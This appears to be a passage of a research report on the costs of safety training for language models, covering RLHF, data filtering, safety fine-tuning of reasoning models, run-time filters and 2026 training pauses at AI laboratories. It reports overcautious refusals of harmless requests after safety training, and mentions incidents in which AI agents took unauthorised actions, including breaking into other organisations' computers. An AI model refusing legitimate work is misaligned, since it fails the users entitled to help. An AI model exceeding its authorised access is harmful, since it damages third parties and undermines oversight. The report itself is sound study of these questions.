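The reinforcement learning in step 3 also made the model worse at some tasks. Its scores fell below GPT-3's on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a text; and on French-to-English translation.

OpenAI repaired much of this by mixing some of the original pretraining into the reinforcement learning. Training then aimed to maximise

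(reward) − β × (drift from the step 1 model) + γ × (success at predicting pretraining text),

where β and γ set how much the second and third terms count. With the third term, the model's HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, and contractors liked its answers about as much as before. Its reading comprehension and translation scores improved but stayed below GPT-3's. OpenAI also tried raising β, which holds the assistant closer to the step 1 model. That lost much more reward and never fully restored the reading comprehension scores.

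Most customers probably didn't notice the remaining losses. Only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for was classification and question answering, which benchmarks mostly test, while about 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of benchmark tasks, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. But a company that wanted only French translations might have been better off with GPT-3.

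### Computation, labour and time

Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning, the first step in training InstructGPT, took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the largest model. Training the final InstructGPT model took 60, or about 1.6% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

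Leike's rough guess of 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost is higher because it also includes researchers' time, software and payments to contractors. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he writes that most of this cost doesn't depend on the size of the model. If aligning a model costs $10 million, that is 10% of the cost of a $100 million model but only 1% of the cost of a $1 billion one. Christiano's goal was for the share to fall in this way. In practice, Leike expects developers to spend more on aligning larger models, because a more expensive model justifies a larger alignment team.

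The delay has also shrunk. The steps must be done in sequence, and most need several rounds of debugging. They took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time of Leike's post it could produce "a pretty good model" within three months because it could reuse much of its data and code. A purely commercial developer would also have needed some of that time.

Leike warns that the delay may not keep shrinking. The method depends on people being able to tell which answer is better. Once models do work that people struggle to judge, developers will need other AI systems to help judge it. Developers were still building the infrastructure for that when Leike wrote.

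### Losses in small models and gains in large ones

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, measured how the overhead depends on a model's size. The first intervention it tested required very little effort. The researchers put a prompt before each request, containing 14 example conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly at every size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores far more than the prompt did.

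A long prompt also requires extra computation on every request. Askell and colleagues avoided this by training the model to behave as if the prompt were there, which moved the overhead from running the model to developing it. Contractors slightly preferred the version with the real prompt, choosing it about 53% of the time.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. They measured the models' average accuracy on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language. Small models were much less accurate after RLHF. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, were more accurate than before when given only the question, and as accurate as before when also given worked examples.

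RLHF may mainly have taught the large models to recognise what a question was asking for. It probably didn't give them new knowledge, because their gain disappeared when both versions saw worked examples. The programming results fit this explanation. RLHF raised the largest model's score on a Python test, but giving the original model a suitable prompt raised it slightly more. The losses in small models may also be partly due to the data, because contractors had judged answers written almost entirely by 52-billion-parameter models.

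The details of training seem to matter as well as the size of the model. OpenAI's models ranged up to 175 billion parameters, but it still saw scores fall on HellaSwag until it mixed in pretraining text. Anthropic's larger models gained on the same benchmark. A result from one laboratory's training recipe may therefore not hold for another's.

### Why new training erases old skills

A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights. Fine-tuning changes whichever weights raise the score on the new task, which can damage other skills, such as the model's French. Researchers call this forgetting, and the score doesn't fall when it happens unless developers add a term like OpenAI's γ.

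Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found that as they trained a model with three billion parameters, its reward rose while its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Its scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. A developer could have kept the common-sense gain by stopping early, but the reward would have been lower.

They tested several other ways to reduce forgetting, including penalties for changing the weights and a method that restricts training to a small set of added weights. All of them reduced forgetting, and all of them also reduced the reward. The best trade-off came from one of the simplest methods, which is to average the model from before RLHF with the model from after it. Each weight becomes

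(1 − α) × (weight before) + α × (weight after),

where α is between 0 and 1. If a weight was 0.2 before RLHF and 0.6 after, and α is 0.5, the averaged weight is 0.4. Setting α to 0 gives back the old model, and setting it to 1 keeps the new one. Averaging needs no further training, so its main cost is testing a few values of α.

Lin and colleagues explain why averaging two working networks can produce another that works. The two models rely on partly different features, or patterns in the text, and the average can draw on both sets. This helps most where the old and new tasks need similar features, as in the network's lower layers, which represent individual words. When the researchers averaged only those layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. They then chose a separate α for each part of the network, which improved the trade-off further.

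They also tried replaying old pretraining text during RLHF, an approach similar to OpenAI's repair. Even with four times as much old text as preference data, replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, probably because the replayed text was only about 0.01% of the original pretraining data and covered very little of what the model had learned. Replay also took considerable extra computation.

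### Changing the pretraining data

Developers can change the text a model learns from instead of correcting the finished model. For *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. In one version, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic articles, stories and other documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. The researchers then described situations to the models and asked which of two actions an AI assistant would take. Adding the synthetic text reduced the rate at which the model chose the harmful action from 45% to 9%. On questions about situations that the synthetic text didn't cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

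Much of the difference remained after fine-tuning. When both models had received the same further training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the other model 9%.

The average score on seven general benchmarks fell from 49% to 45%, a relative loss of about 8%. Scores on two tests of everyday and scientific reasoning each fell by 11 points, while the score for following instructions didn't change. The researchers could train each version only once, because each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 (a leading AI chip), so they couldn't measure how much of the loss was due to chance.

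Developers can avoid most of the expense by adding the synthetic text late in training. In one version, the researchers trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, or pieces of words, half of them synthetic, which added only about 0.2% to the original 550 billion. After fine-tuning, this model averaged 47% on benchmarks and chose the harmful action 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model trained on synthetic text throughout. But the test offered only two written choices, and these models were too weak for the researchers to test their behavior on real tasks.

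Developers can also remove text from training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They first searched every document for terms on a list. Nearly 92% of documents passed, and a small classifier judged the rest, using 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The share of chip time was probably higher. The filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, or 2,880 chip-hours. That is about 14% of the 20,000 chip-hours in *Alignment Pretraining*, which used models of the same size and almost the same amount of text. The two percentages can both be right if the small classifier left much of each chip's capacity unused. Either way, the filtering only has to be done once, since a developer can train any number of models on the filtered text.

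O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing biology, for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining withstood.

The result depends on which abilities count as unrelated. The stricter of the two filters removed every document that the term search flagged, about 8% of the total, without using the classifier to check whether each one was dangerous. A biologist who used the model would lose some harmless knowledge as well. The filtered models can still use information they are given, so she could recover part of that knowledge by pasting the relevant papers into her request, but an attacker with the same papers could do this too.

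### Changing only a few tokens

At the other end of the process, researchers have tried to make safety fine-tuning disturb as little of the model as possible. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, start with an existing assistant and proceed in three steps:

1. They compare the signals inside the model when it reads harmful and harmless requests. From the difference they calculate a "refusal direction". Adding this to the signals at one layer creates a teacher, a copy of the model that refuses everything.
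2. They find the 50 tokens whose probability rises most consistently when the model becomes the teacher.
3. The original model answers 100 harmful requests, and training moves its probabilities for those 50 tokens towards the teacher's. The training score ignores all other tokens.

The 100 requests are fewer than 1% of what earlier methods used, although the first step takes another 160 harmful and 160 harmless ones.

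The table shows results for four assistants. The first pair of columns gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded on seven safety tests. The second pair gives the average score on five tests of general ability. The third pair gives the score on one of those five, AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the assistant's answers to those of an older model. The averages are recalculated from the individual scores, because two of the published averages don't match those scores.

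| Assistant | Harmful requests, before | After | General ability, before | After | AlpacaEval, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 71.7 | 71.4 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 1.6% | 68.9 | 69.2 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 63.8 | 62.9 | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 63.6 | 63.2 | 96.2 | 95.3 |

General ability changed by less than one point in every case. The safety gain was large for the two Qwen models and small for the two Llama models. All four were already fairly safe, so these figures measure the overhead of making them safer. The overhead of their earlier safety training remains unknown.

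Other methods in the same comparison did far more damage. One cut Llama-3-8B's score on school mathematics problems from 66% to 1%, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded barely changed. Another, which trained on an equal mixture of helpfulness and safety preferences, raised that share from 3.8% to 15.8% and also lowered general ability. A large loss of ability after safety training may therefore be due to a poor method, and doesn't show that the model became safer.

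### Filters at run time

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter that blocks suspicious requests or answers. If the filter is a separate model one-tenth the size of the assistant and reads everything the assistant reads and writes, it adds roughly 10% to the cost of running the system.

Some filters need much less computation. Bai and colleagues built one that measures how far the assistant's internal signals for a request are from its signals for ordinary, helpful conversations. The assistant already computes these signals, so the filter adds little work. Without any harmful examples, the filter ranked a random harmful request as more unusual than a random harmless one about 85% of the time. Ten harmful examples raised this to 94%. With the same number of examples but signals from a model with only 13 million parameters, the figure was 86%. Running a separate model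 of that size would add about 0.03% to the computation of a 52-billion-parameter assistant.

False refusals are harder to reduce because almost all requests are legitimate. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter stops 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it stops 90 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so 98% of the requests it stops are harmless. To stop fewer harmless requests than harmful ones, it would have to stop fewer than about one in 1,100 harmless requests. A developer can reach that rate by making the filter more accurate, which may take more computation, or more lenient, which lets more harmful requests through.

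Developers can adjust a filter without retraining the assistant. But a filter protects only systems whose developers keep the weights private, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the filter.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness counted separately

Bai and colleagues concluded that there is little reason to deploy a model without alignment training. The argument for a negative overhead depends largely on results like theirs and OpenAI's. Both compare the trained model with the base model, so they give a single figure for the combined effect of making the model helpful and making it harmless.

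InstructGPT is mostly evidence about helpfulness. During training, OpenAI told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness over harmlessness, and it didn't train the model to refuse harmful requests. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when people told it to be respectful, about the same amount without that instruction, and much more than GPT-3 when people asked for toxic text. The training made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Leike also notes that the contractors' preference for the 1.3-billion-parameter version doesn't account for content restrictions, which could make a model less useful by making it refuse legitimate requests.

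Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, contractors asked the model for assistance and chose the better answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful one. The researchers found that a reward model trained on only one kind of judgement did much worse than chance at predicting the other. For example, a reward model trained only on helpfulness usually scored the more harmful answer higher.

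The conflict also appeared in the assistants. Early versions gave the same exaggerated response to every sensitive subject. For example, they advised users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. The researchers attribute this to training too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. Refusing is easier to learn than answering helpfully, and it already gets a high harmlessness score. They partly fixed the problem by increasing the share of helpfulness requests in training.

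Larger models handle the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training their reward models, which score an assistant's answers, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by only 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones. If so, this part of the overhead should shrink as models improve, though these figures don't measure the assistants themselves.

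Anthropic also trained models only to be helpful, which serve as a baseline for measuring the overhead of harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes using them as the starting point for training assistants that are also harmless. Models that Anthropic trained on judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness were significantly more harmless than the helpful-only models. Bai and colleagues describe the models trained on both as still very helpful, which suggests a modest overhead but doesn't show that harmlessness training made them more helpful.

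*SafeSteer* makes nearly the same comparison, because it adds safety to models that already work as assistants. The four models' average ability hardly changed, but each lost about one to two points on AlpacaEval, the test closest to what a user would notice. The real loss could be larger, because AlpacaEval's judge compares the models with an older one that is easy to beat, and none of the 12 benchmarks directly counts refusals of legitimate requests.

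Developers can profit from some kinds of harmlessness. For example, a shop that uses a language model to answer its customers doesn't want it to insult them. But when a model refuses to help plan a bank robbery, the refusal benefits the bank and makes the product less useful to the user who asked. Buyers have little reason to pay for that kind of safety, so developers can't count on the market to reward it as it rewarded helpfulness.

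This remaining overhead depends partly on what developers teach the model to do instead. Anthropic's contractors had marked only the worse of two answers to a provocation, so the models learned what to avoid but had no examples of excellent replies. Bai and colleagues wanted future contractors to choose the best reply, so that a model could learn to explain why a request is harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. Such a model would still refuse to help with the robbery, but it would be less likely to send every unhappy user to a therapist.

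## Reasoning models given safety training

Safety training can also make reasoning models worse at working through problems step by step. In *Safety Tax* (March 2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues measured this damage in a two-stage process. Developers first train a model to reason, which makes it less safe, and then train it for safety, which makes it reason worse.

### Two stages and two losses

The experiment began with an assistant called Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had already trained it to reason, producing a model called s1.1-32B. Huang and colleagues carried out the second stage, fine-tuning s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful requests with model responses. They did this separately with two datasets:

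- **DirectRefusal:** the reasoning is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", and a short refusal follows.
- **SafeChain:** the model reasons at length about the request before it declines. Asked for classified information, for example, it considers why someone might want it and what the law says.

The reasoning score is the average accuracy on AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions). To measure harmfulness, Huang and colleagues asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions and had a moderation model judge the answers.

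| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model's reasoning accuracy fell 31 points, to below that of the assistant without reasoning training. The model solved four of the AIME problems, compared with 12 before safety training. Training with SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original assistant.

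The harmfulness score counts trivial and serious questions alike. One question, for example, was what "the f word" is in Spanish. The reasoning model found it after hundreds of words of thought. The SafeChain version also tried to answer but wrongly concluded that Spanish has no such word. Only the DirectRefusal version refused.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two other reasoning models built from the same assistant. DirectRefusal lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one of them, LIMO-32B, by eight points without making it safer. Its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

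Safety training took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain on eight H200s, which are leading AI chips. Nearly all the overhead in this experiment was therefore lost performance.

Reasoning training can reduce safety by much less than it did in s1.1-32B. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be turned on and off without changing the weights. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points across four model sizes. The increase was statistically significant in the three smaller models but not in the largest, which has eight billion parameters. The comparison isolates the effect of reasoning before answering, but not the effect of the training that taught the models to reason.

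### Why the examples matter

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to write text like the examples it is trained on. Every example in DirectRefusal trains the model to think for one sentence and then stop. Nothing limits this effect to harmful requests, so the model may also become less likely to reason at length about a mathematics problem. SafeChain's examples at least preserve the habit of working through a question.

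Length can't be the whole explanation, though. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by only one point, compared with seven and eight for the other two models. Another DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, and Huang and colleagues suggest that they did less damage because they resembled what the model already wrote. The examples also made the model only slightly safer, reducing harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%.

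In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B. Besides DirectRefusal, they used STAR-1 and R1-ACT, two datasets in which the model reasons about whether a request is harmful. Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with DirectRefusal, 40.7% with STAR-1 and 21.1% with R1-ACT, so writing safety examples as reasoning doesn't guarantee a small loss.

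Safety training also made the models refuse harmless requests. Xie and colleagues tested them on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Before safety training, s1.1-7B refused none of these. It refused about half after training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1, and 19% after training on R1-ACT, which includes harmless requests that the model should answer.

### Safety examples in the model's own style

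The repair that Xie and colleagues propose is to have the model rewrite the safety examples before training on them:

1. The model receives the reasoning from an example and expresses it in its own words. It does the same with the answer.
2. A filter rejects rewritten text that runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it. The original text takes its place.
3. Fine-tuning then proceeds as before, on the new examples.

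The table shows average reasoning accuracy across four benchmarks. One of the benchmarks is different for the 32-billion-parameter model, so that model's scores aren't directly comparable with those of the other models.

| Model and safety data | Before safety training | After training on original examples | After training on rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8% | 18.5% | 48.7% |
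| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8% | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8% | 21.1% | 42.3% |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4% | 47.0% | 60.1% |

Rewriting reduced the loss in every case but never removed it. With DirectRefusal, the smaller model lost nine points instead of 39, and the larger one lost eight instead of 21. With STAR-1, rewriting recovered only about three of the 17 lost points.

Some of the recovered ability may come from weaker safety training. In the larger model, the average share of unsafe responses on three safety tests was 3.0% with the original DirectRefusal examples and 6.1% with the rewritten ones. Both figures are far below the 72.4% before safety training, but the difference would matter to a developer with a strict safety requirement.

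To check the role of style, Xie and colleagues compared the models' answers to mathematics problems before and after safety training. As they used more of the original DirectRefusal examples, the new answers became less accurate and less similar to the old ones. When they kept the number of examples at 600 and rewrote a growing share of them, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. This supports their explanation, but rewriting can also change an example's length and content, so the experiment doesn't isolate style.

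Safety training did not reduce reasoning ability in one test, where Xie and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on the rewritten examples instead of adjusting all the model's weights. The 7-billion-parameter model then scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its original 57.8%, and 98.7% of its responses on the three safety tests were safe. However, the same method with the original examples left all three safety scores unchanged, so it apparently taught the model almost nothing. The result with the rewritten examples needs to be repeated on other models and datasets before anyone can treat the method as a general solution.

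The development overhead is low because the model only has to rewrite about 1,000 examples. Even fewer might be enough to make it refuse. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised the smaller model's average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, which suggests that it could already recognise harmful requests and only had to learn to refuse them. But those ten examples also made it refuse almost half the harmless requests in XSTest.

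### Learning from its own answers

A model can also produce its own safety examples from the start. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to refuse, use a second model to discard unsafe responses, and fine-tune the first model on the rest. For Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, this method gave a safer model than GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, with similar reasoning ability. It took about one-seventh as long, including the time to generate the examples.

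In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) let a model answer requests as it normally would. The method then checks how a frozen copy of the model, given added safety instructions, would have continued at each token, and trains the model to be more like the copy. This gave a better combination of safety and reasoning than training on finished examples. The advantage was largest in small models, at 8.9 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5.5 points for the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion.

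*EOPSA* (2026) points out that early in this process, an unsafe model starts many of its answers badly, and the copy's corrections are unreliable when it has to continue from a bad start. The paper also finds that about 80% of the training signal comes from about 8% of the tokens, such as those where an answer turns into a refusal. Much of the remaining signal reflects differences in style unrelated to safety, and training on it can damage general ability. The proposed method therefore trains only on the tokens that matter for safety, much as *SafeSteer* did with ordinary assistants.

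### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

Huang and colleagues used only fine-tuning on examples and noted that reinforcement learning might give different results. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model for safety and reasoning at the same time. After a short warm-up on 100 examples, they trained the model on harmful requests, mathematics problems, programming tasks and questions from other subjects.

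A program can check whether a mathematical answer is right or code works, but safety is harder to check. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, therefore grades each response on four points: whether the model recognises the danger in its reasoning, whether the response contains anything harmful, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether the refusal offers useful advice. Its grades matched human annotators' grades 90 to 94% of the time, so the safety rewards are less reliable than the checks on mathematics and code.

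Each training step has to combine two changes to the weights. Let s be the change that would most improve safety and r the change that would most improve reasoning, each written as a list of numbers with one number per weight. If the product s·r is negative, the safety change would make reasoning worse. Sun and colleagues then replace s with

s − (s·r / r·r) × r,

which removes the conflicting part and leaves the rest. In a model with only two weights, suppose r is (1, 0) and s is (−3, 4). The product s·r is −3, so the adjusted safety change is (0, 4). It no longer pushes the first weight in the direction that harms reasoning, but the safety change has shrunk from a length of 5 to 4.

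Sun and colleagues state that this effectively eliminates the safety tax. Their proof shows that the adjusted change doesn't harm reasoning in the limit of very small steps. For the finite steps used in practice, the proof only puts an upper bound on the loss. The method calculates r from the reasoning problems that conflict least with safety, so it gives the least protection to the skills that conflict most.

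The table shows the results for three models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger reasoning model, R1. The published safety average for the 14-billion-parameter model before safety training doesn't match the model's individual scores, so the table uses an average recalculated from those scores.

| Parameters | Safety, before | Safety, after | General ability, before | General ability, after | Largest fall on one general benchmark |
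|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 | 2.0 points (mathematics) |
| 7 billion | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 6.0 points (programming) |
| 14 billion | 60.8 | 94.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 3.1 points (general knowledge) |

On average, general ability hardly changed, and two of the three models improved slightly. But scores fell on some individual benchmarks, so "eliminates" is too strong. After safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved ten fewer of the programming benchmark's 166 problems, although some of that difference could be chance.

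The adjustment to the safety change explains only a small part of this success. Without the adjustment, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH500 instead of 93.1%. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only safe responses, lowered the three models' average general-ability scores by 0.9 to 3.7 points, far less than the 31 points s1.1-32B lost with DirectRefusal.

STAR-1 lowered the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average score by four points, while s1.1-7B lost 17 points in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. The two experiments used different benchmarks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, whether safety training causes a large loss seems to depend on the model, data and training settings.

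Safety training raised the share of harmless requests that Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model refused from 4.7% to 47.7%, on three tests designed to provoke needless refusals. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced this to 22.3%, but it also lowered the average score on two safety tests from 99.0 to 96.1. The 7-billion-parameter results in the table appear to come from the version trained without harmless requests, which refused nearly half of them in testing, since the safety scores in the table match that version's.

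The development overhead is greater than for fine-tuning because the model has to write several responses to each request and GPT-4o has to grade each one for safety. Training the smaller models took up to 160 steps on eight H200 GPUs. Sun and colleagues describe the extra computation for adjusting the safety change as marginal compared with the whole training run.

They also applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, using 500 steps on 1,024 Ascend chips. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The main comparison includes no mathematics or programming scores for this model, so it provides little evidence about whether the model kept its reasoning ability.

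### Training for both goals together

Apart from DeepSeek-R1, the models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the researchers work at universities. They usually started with a finished reasoning model and added safety training afterwards. This is the right comparison for someone who wants to make a downloaded open model safer, but a large developer can choose the order of training and mix reasoning and safety data throughout.

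DeepSeek's own process separated reasoning and safety training less strictly than the two-stage experiment did. Huang and colleagues quote its report on R1, which describes a later stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness "while simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment method also makes reasoning part of safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which a reasoning model receives written safety rules and produces reasoning about them. Developers then use that reasoning for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

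Results from *SAVeR²* suggest that training for safety and general reasoning together helps somewhat. When Sun and colleagues left general reasoning problems out of training, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by 2.5 points on MATH500 and 3.6 points on the programming benchmark, and its average safety didn't improve.

OLMo 3 is an open family of models whose developers released versions from each stage of training, which lets researchers study more of the process. Latif and colleagues compared OLMo 3's two main branches, one trained for ordinary answers and one for reasoning. Both began with the same base model, which gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in one safety test. The finished ordinary assistant gave unsafe answers to 3.9%, and the finished reasoning model to 7.6%. On a second test, the figures were 35.4% for the base model, 9.8% for the assistant and 15.3% for the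 reasoning model.

The OLMo 3 reasoning model is less safe than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the gap is small compared with the 44-point rise in harmful answers that Huang and colleagues found after reasoning training. The two models were also trained on different data, so reasoning may not be the cause of the gap. These figures also don't measure how much reasoning ability the safety training took away, which would require a baseline trained in the same way but without the safety data.

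## Pauses and withheld releases at AI laboratories in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed parts of their own work to make it safer. Their decisions provide evidence about delay from real projects, in addition to hypothetical examples like Yudkowsky's. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions, including breaking into other organisations' computers.

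### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning. On 18 August, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its engineers used the time to secure the research computers and monitor more of what the models did. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

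After another incident in September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that this model was separate from the models in the training pause.

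Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). They mostly concerned training environments, the scored tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to pretraining as well, in an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

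| Date | What the company stopped or postponed | How long | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Anthropic: changes to its training environments | About a month | Anthropic |
| From early April | Anthropic: most new product features, while about 150 product engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy | Until early summer for most teams | Anthropic |
| Before 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | OpenAI |
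| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | More than two weeks | OpenAI |
| Before 31 August | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | Anthropic |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | The Tribune |
| October | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | thezvi, quoting the Wall Street Journal |
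| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic: start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | StanislavKrym, quoting Amodei |

Both of OpenAI's general pauses have ended. Anthropic had restarted most of its reinforcement learning by 31 August, although some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring software. Rojas (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, that Anthropic's pretraining delay affects only a future generation of models, not those customers can use now.

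Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Its writer still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

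Companies may also disclose a pause late. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed its own pauses 12 days later.

### Two weeks out of eight

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and began rolling out its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The two-week pause was 25% of the eight weeks between them. If the pause delayed the release by the full two weeks, the interval would otherwise have been six weeks and the delay lengthened it by 33%, but neither percentage measures the safety overhead.

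Building a model can take longer than the time between two releases. OpenAI was already assessing Astra's hacking ability by 7 August, so it had probably started work on the model well before it released Sol. If Astra took 26 weeks including the two-week pause, the pause would account for about 8% of that time.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, other research, and work on customer products during the pause. A team that can't train its largest model may use the time for tasks it would have had to do later anyway.

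The paused training may not have determined the release date either. Suppose a model needs four more weeks of training and its safeguards need six more weeks of testing, and the two can run at the same time. A two-week pause in training would not delay the release, because both would finish after six weeks. If training needs six weeks and testing needs four, the same pause would delay the release by two weeks.

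OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. The delay to the release could therefore have been shorter or longer than two weeks. The largest run can't have delayed this release, because OpenAI had planned that run for later versions of Astra.

An outsider can't calculate the delay without knowing when OpenAI would have released Astra without the extra safety work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted on 7 August that the release timing was unclear.

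Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* describes a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale work is continuing during Anthropic's six-week delay and will recover part of the lost time, but far from all of it. If pretraining starts six weeks late, the finished model should therefore be less than six weeks late. He also acknowledges that the delay could grow.

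Anthropic has kept releasing products in the meantime. Tech Trenches lists Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. These releases are consistent with a delay that mainly affects later models, but safety work may still have affected their dates.

### The continuing cost of the requirement

Even an exact figure for the delay would not separate the time a company lost by meeting a safety requirement from the time it lost by repairing earlier neglect or withholding a finished model.

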